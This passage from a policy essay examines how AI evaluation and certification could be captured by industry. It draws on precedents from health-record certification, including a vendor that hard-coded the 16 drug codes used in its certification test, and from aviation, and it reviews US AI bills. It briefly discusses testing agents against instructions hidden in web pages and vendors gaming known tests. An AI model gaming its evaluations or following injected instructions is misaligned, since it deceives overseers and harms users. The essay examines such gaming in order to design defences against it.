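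A reference implementation needs an open licence with no limits on use, but the SQLite case shows that even putting the code in the public domain isn't enough to prevent lock-in. The standard should also state that its text takes priority over the code when the two conflict. Otherwise a committee can correct a rule and find that the software still enforces the old one. Several institutions should share the cost of maintenance so that a budget cut in one country can't stop the work.

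Above all, someone should build a second implementation before the test acquires legal force. An authority could ask engineers who had never seen the reference code to build a harness from the written test method. Both harnesses would then test the same 20 agents. If the results differed on which agents passed, the committee could correct the text before a company lost a certificate over an ambiguous sentence. AI coding agents should make this fairly cheap, but the authority would have to make sure the same model didn't write both versions, because both might then contain the same misinterpretation of the text.

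## Does certification by a regulator prevent capture?

A clearly written standard and two independent test harnesses don't settle who runs the official test or who can refuse a certificate. A regulator could take over those decisions. The US government did so for electronic health records, the software doctors use to keep patients' files, order tests and prescribe drugs. This is the closest precedent for AI because the product is complicated software that changes often. An industry-founded certifier was also already operating when the government tied billions of dollars to certification.

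### A certifier with industry founders

*The Certification Commission for Healthcare Information Technology (CCHIT) Update* (Leavitt, 2005) described a deadlock in the market for electronic health records. Doctors were waiting for lower costs, vendors couldn't cut costs until more doctors bought, and insurers wouldn't offer subsidies until they knew the products worked. Three health technology associations founded CCHIT in 2004, and gave it seed money, to break the deadlock with a pass-or-fail certificate. Mark Leavitt, its chairman, had been chief medical officer of HIMSS, one of the three associations.

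CCHIT tried to balance its membership by giving healthcare providers, vendors and those who pay for care two to four seats each. Government representatives had no vote. How CCHIT chose requirements probably mattered more than how it divided the seats. A feature became compulsory in the first year only if it was essential and vendors already offered it widely. An essential feature that was a year or two away could go on a list for later tests.

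Limiting the test to features that products already had made some sense, since a test that no product can pass helps nobody. But it let vendors keep a feature out of the test by not building it. A committee on AI agents would create the same problem if it set the pass mark for resisting instructions hidden in web pages at the level the leading agents had already reached.

Anyone could comment on the drafts, but vendors commented far more than patients. Of about 100 submissions in the first public consultation, 29% came from vendors and 1% from consumers.

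### The complaint about large vendors

The government gave CCHIT a $7.5 million contract in 2005 and formally recognised it in 2006. Over the next three years it certified more than 250 products, according to testimony by its executive director (Ray 2014, *ONC HIT Certification Program*). In February 2009 Congress made the certificate much more valuable by promising payments to doctors and hospitals that made meaningful use of certified records. HCPLive quoted David Kibbe, an adviser to the American Academy of Family Physicians, who questioned giving a "vendor-founded, -funded and -driven organization" the exclusive right to decide which software taxpayers would pay for.

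Versel's *Critics charge HIMSS-CCHIT connection 'too cozy'* reported that an executive of the vendor Allscripts was a CCHIT trustee. Several large vendors also had people among the 21 commissioners, who approved the test criteria. Certification fees were $35,000. Hayward Zwerling, a doctor who sold a small uncertified product, put the full cost at $100,000 to $200,000, including changes to the software. As in Salop and Scheffman's model, a cost like this hurts small vendors more than large ones.

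CCHIT denied favouritism and pointed out that its volunteer groups published their minutes and invited comments. HealthLeaders Media reported Leavitt's argument that excluding vendors would probably exclude two-thirds to three-quarters of the people who had worked in the field. That is a good reason to include vendors in the discussions, but it doesn't follow that they should vote on the final criteria. The critics named no requirement that CCHIT had written to keep a competitor out, and 250 certificates in three years suggest that many companies could afford the test.

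### The government writes the test

In August 2009 the HIT Policy Committee, a federal advisory committee, recommended that the government set the criteria and that several organisations certify products, according to Health Imaging's *CCHIT sole EHR certifier for now*. One reason, American Medical News (2009) reported, was criticism that CCHIT both set the criteria and certified the products. The government largely followed this advice. Its health technology office wrote the criteria, the standards agency NIST wrote the test procedures and tools, and private bodies needed accreditation before they could test or certify. The committee welcomed the separation of testing from certification, and also wanted someone to check whether products still met the criteria after customers had bought them.

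Industry no longer controlled the text, but the new tests had other problems. Ray complained that NIST's procedures had not gone through formal comment or validation, and that many of the 2014 tests had already needed several revisions. CCHIT had lost influence and was hardly neutral, but frequent revisions do burden companies, which have to keep changing their products.

CCHIT left the programme in January 2014 and planned to advise vendors, among others, on how to meet the requirements, so people who knew the tests well would be helping companies pass them.

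The government's later tools were more open. Inferno, a free open-source program, tests whether a record system lets other software read its data through a standard interface. Any vendor can run it before the official test, and anyone can check its code for mistakes. Later rules also required vendors to test certified functions each year where customers used them.

### Sixteen drug codes

Government criteria and accredited testers apparently did not prevent cheating in the certification of electronic health records software. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, a certified product had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. The test used only 16 codes, and eClinicalWorks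 allegedly typed those 16 directly into its software.

The software also allegedly failed to record some users' actions correctly and to meet the rules on moving patients' data to another vendor's system. The data-transfer rules were meant to make it easier for doctors to switch vendors, so a false certificate could hide lock-in.

*Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) found six settlements between vendors and the government, totaling $379.8 million. Four involved alleged false certification, and in three of those the vendor had allegedly written test answers into its software. More than 76,000 clinicians used the six vendors' products in the years concerned. The vendors admitted no wrongdoing. The settlements can't show how many other vendors cheated undetected.

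Apathy and colleagues suggest that vendors shouldn't know the specific tests in advance. If the certifier had drawn 16 codes at random each time, a product that recognised half of all codes would have passed about once in 65,000 attempts. One that recognised 95% would have passed 44% of the time, so the certifier would need more codes to catch smaller faults. With 100 codes, that product would have passed less than 1% of the time. For AI agents, a regulator could publish the harness and the scoring rules but draw new hidden instructions for every test.

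The eClinicalWorks case began with a whistleblower, a software technician who had worked for New York City and received about $30 million of the settlement. The law that allowed this reward covers false claims for federal money. If private employers had paid for a screening agent, a technician who found that it recognised only the test's own attacks would have no such reward. An AI certification law would therefore need its own penalties for cheating and protection for people who report it.

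### What happened to competition

The number of electronic health record (EHR) vendors grew at first. A study of 3,447 hospitals found more vendors in the market between 2006 and 2010, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Government initiatives 'substantially' impact EHR market*. Doctors who claimed the federal payments in 2011 and most of 2012 used products from 353 vendors, according to *Evolving Vendor Market for HITECH-Certified Ambulatory EHR Products*. Sixteen companies had three-quarters of that market, but it was still highly competitive. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) found that the payment programme had increased competition, and Healthcare IT News' *Unfreezing the health IT market* gave the government part of the credit for replacing the industry's own certification.

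The hospital market then became much more concentrated. Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) report in *A problem of Epic proportion* that the market's concentration index rose from 1,452 in 2012 to more than 2,500 in 2018, on the same scale that Johnson and colleagues used for web vendors. Over those six years, the share of hospital beds covered by Epic, now the largest vendor, rose from 20.6% to 46.5%, and it reached 54.9% in 2024.

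Critics disagree about how certification contributed to this. *Unintended Consequences of Data Sharing Under the Meaningful Use Program* argues that small vendors couldn't afford repeated certification, and *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* notes that large vendors met the criteria faster when time was short. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue instead that certification was too weak because it didn't test how products performed in real use, so poor products passed and hospitals turned to vendors with a good reputation. Both criticisms could be true, since a test can be expensive and still give buyers little useful information.

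However, neither explains why hospitals and doctors' practices ended up so differently. Mandeville, Rahman and Gardner (2020) found that in Rhode Island the market among outpatient doctors stayed competitive from 2009 to 2017, while the market among hospital doctors became highly concentrated in 2015. The federal programme required certified software in both. If the cost of certification had been the main cause, it should have reduced competition more among small practices, where small vendors could most easily compete. In the hospital market, that cost was trivial. Kaiser Permanente chose Epic in 2003 for a project worth $1.8 billion, and the $200,000 cost of certification is about 0.01% of that.

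Hospital mergers probably explain more of Epic's dominance than certification does. *Leveraging Health Information Technology for Accountable Care* cites an analysis in which 35% of hospitals switched to their new owner's vendor within three years of a merger. The network effect is also strong. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research in which hospitals with the same vendor were more than five times as likely to exchange patient data. Certification may have helped large vendors somewhat, mainly through its deadlines, but it is unlikely to be the main reason Epic dominates.

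### When a regulator hands the checks back

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let approved employees of aircraft makers carry out safety checks on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on its planes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

A U.S. House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had overseen Boeing poorly and that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

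The FAA's delegation of checks to manufacturers' own staff had worked well enough for decades, and no regulator can inspect every part of an aircraft itself. But passengers could tell little from the FAA's name on a certificate about who had done the checking. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own staff to interpret its tests would run the same risk, and it would probably have fewer experts than the FAA to notice problems.

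### What American AI laws require so far

US lawmakers have begun to give outside evaluators of AI a legal role. Many of the laws and bills call these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning bodies that the government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the status of these laws in October 2026.

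Illinois has the most demanding law, SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. That leaves room for dispute over whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer is independent.

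California lets a state agency approve evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them, whereas a developer could face a compulsory audit in Illinois by an auditor nobody has approved. Under California's SB 813, which became law in September, the agency can designate evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

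Connecticut's pilot programme is also voluntary, with up to five approved evaluators, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives the certificate financial value, as the presumption of conformity does in Europe, and gives companies a reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they ask of developers:

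- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have required an assessment every six months by evaluators with a Commerce Department licence.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

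Anthropic circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. Under it, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues note that such a risk meant a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A screening agent that leaked a million applicants' files would probably fall well short of that threshold.

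An earlier federal draft, from June, would have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection could attract evaluators who fear being sued over an honest mistake. It would also remove much of the pressure that the Hydrolevel ruling put on standards bodies to watch their own officials.

### What each design leaves to the vendor

A regulator can take over different parts of the process, and the effect on capture depends on which parts it leaves alone.

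| What the public authority does | What the AI company no longer controls | What it may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models itself | Who runs the test | Information and access, and lobbying of the authority |
| Licenses evaluators | Who is allowed to test | Which licensed evaluator it hires |
| Assigns an evaluator | Which evaluator it gets | Payment, later consulting work and job offers |
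| Pays evaluators from a pooled fund | The evaluator's fee | The choice of evaluator, unless someone else assigns it |
| Writes the specification | The wording of the test | Nearly everything after that, if it tests itself |

An authority can combine these designs. Licensing alone probably does the least to address the conflict of interest in the Gujarat trial, where certified auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

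Testing by the state removes the vendor's choice, but only if the state can act on the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation requirement on developers. A public laboratory without enforcement power can warn people about a model but can't keep it off the market.

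### Hadfield and Clark's market in regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private regulators would write their own rules for achieving those outcomes and compete for clients. The government would audit them and could license only those that met its targets.

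They argue that both of the usual approaches fall short, because legislatures and agencies can't turn broad aims into technical rules quickly enough and industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters can't remove. They also think private regulators would invest in new technology for monitoring AI, which the public sector is unlikely to build. A private regulator could work in many countries under separate licences, which would suit products sold worldwide.

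Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market and benefit from choosing its regulator. The first version of the proposal was published in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, but Clark then worked at OpenAI, another AI developer. His interest is a reason to examine the proposal carefully rather than to dismiss it.

Competition between private regulators is the weak point of this scheme, because a company could look for the most lenient one, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. The government's audit of results is supposed to prevent this, and it could work well for common harms. Suppose private regulators A and B each oversee screening agents that handle 10 million applications a year, and the government allows one leaked file per 100,000 applications, or 100 a year for each regulator. A's clients leak 100 files and B's leak 200. That gap is far too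 large to be chance, so the government could warn B or take away its licence, if companies report their leaks.

Regulators are much harder to judge when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. If A's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and B's have a 2% chance, there is a 74% chance that neither will have had one after ten years. The government would see two clean records, and the company that chose B would have saved money. Yet the recent American laws and bills mostly apply to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, where a market in regulators would get the least useful feedback. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach won't suit every case. It looks more promising for hiring software or banking than for the most advanced AI models.

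### Who collects the money and who assigns the work

Kalkar and colleagues propose barring AI companies from choosing their evaluators. One public or non-profit body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would submit test plans as part of their bids. The administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would rotate the work if several bidders qualified. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not just because it expected a bad result.

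Evaluators would be paid for doing the planned work, whatever they found. A protected part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto. Evaluators couldn't sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they assess. These rules resemble the Gujarat reform and would prevent much of what makes the Accenture agreement with Anthropic worrying.

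Kalkar and colleagues' examples from other industries are less convincing than the design. US companies must help fund the board that oversees auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees support government reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. The UK's financial regulator comes closer to the design because it can appoint an outside expert and make the firm pay, but it orders these reviews only for particular firms and can also let the firm make the appointment. None of these examples shows that a fund can assign private evaluators to a whole industry year after year, so the Gujarat trial is still better evidence.

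Some of the paper's writers belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from such a fund. But their proposal would restrict evaluators quite heavily, and they acknowledge that most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet.

### Public specifications in Europe

The EU can also write the technical requirements itself instead of leaving them to private committees. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the European Commission may adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, such as one that doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It may do so only if it also expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. Meeting a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as meeting a harmonised standard.

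Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want the Commission to use this power more readily. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their two-track proposal. Private standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the other standards, where companies' interests conflict with other people's or the subject is politically contested.

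The division makes sense because a plug and a hiring system raise very different questions, but it is harder to apply within a single test. The format of a log is technical, but a decision to pass a system when 5% of attacks succeed affects applicants who never agreed to the risk. A company that expected a better result from a private committee would argue that the pass mark was technical too. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out clear criteria for choosing a track.

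Some saw the delays at JTC 21 as an opportunity for the Commission to step in, but legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules instead. The Commission would also have struggled to write the specifications itself, since it had about a dozen officials to review the existing drafts. It would need outside experts, many of them from the same companies that take part in JTC 21, though it could publish their names, employers and comments.

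Under a public specification, vendors would still assess most high-risk systems themselves. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, therefore recommend compulsory independent audits. Two of them work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could sell such audits, but the gap they identify is real.

### Too few experts, and too much pressure

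All of these designs need people who can evaluate AI well, and there aren't many. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that evaluators often share the staff's views about risk. Leavitt made much the same point about health records when defending vendors' seats.

Evaluation methods are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A licence could make a weak method look official. Kalkar and colleagues suggest licensing evaluators only for particular kinds of work, and adding requirements as researchers validate better methods. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to decide, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding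 information. A regulator could check an evaluator's competence by slipping test cases with known answers into its normal work, as some forensic laboratories do.

A regulator may be under pressure even if no company has captured it. Ray recalled that the federal government wanted doctors to adopt electronic records as quickly as possible, so the authority that set the test also wanted many products to pass. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI would have a similar conflict, and could use its control of licences to punish an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it.

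Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political changes, unstable budgets and government salary limits, perhaps by making it a non-profit. But CCHIT was also a non-profit, so that status alone doesn't prevent capture. Independence from politicians helps only if companies can't gain the influence that politicians lose, so the law would have to specify who appoints the board and bar anyone with a stake in the result from voting.

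### Slow rules and small evaluators

According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months. Annual audits in Illinois could therefore miss five releases between one audit and the next. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, or about nine releases. A legislature can't update a test that quickly, but it could write the duty and the penalties into law and let the regulator replace the test's attacks and scoring rules, with a short public consultation and a published reason for each change.

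Ray's experience is a warning against rushing this. CCHIT had learned to write its tests alongside the criteria and try them out before launch, so it found out early which requirements were hard to test. A regulator that skipped the trial run might finish two months sooner but then have to issue corrections for a year.

Licence rules can also protect established evaluators. If security checks, staff certificates and paperwork cost $300,000 a year, a large consulting firm could easily pay, but a research group with an income of $1 million would lose 30% of it. Anthropic's draft would avoid this by requiring no licence, but it would also let developers hire any evaluator they liked.

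Kalkar and colleagues would instead scale the requirements to the evaluator's size. A small group might show detailed protocols and declarations of interest rather than employ a compliance team. It could qualify for only one subject or join a larger team, and part of the fund would support newcomers. Security requirements are harder to relax for small groups, because a model stolen from a small laboratory does as much damage as one stolen from a large laboratory. The fund could pay for secure test sites open to any licensed evaluator, so a university group wouldn't have to build its own before bidding for its first job.
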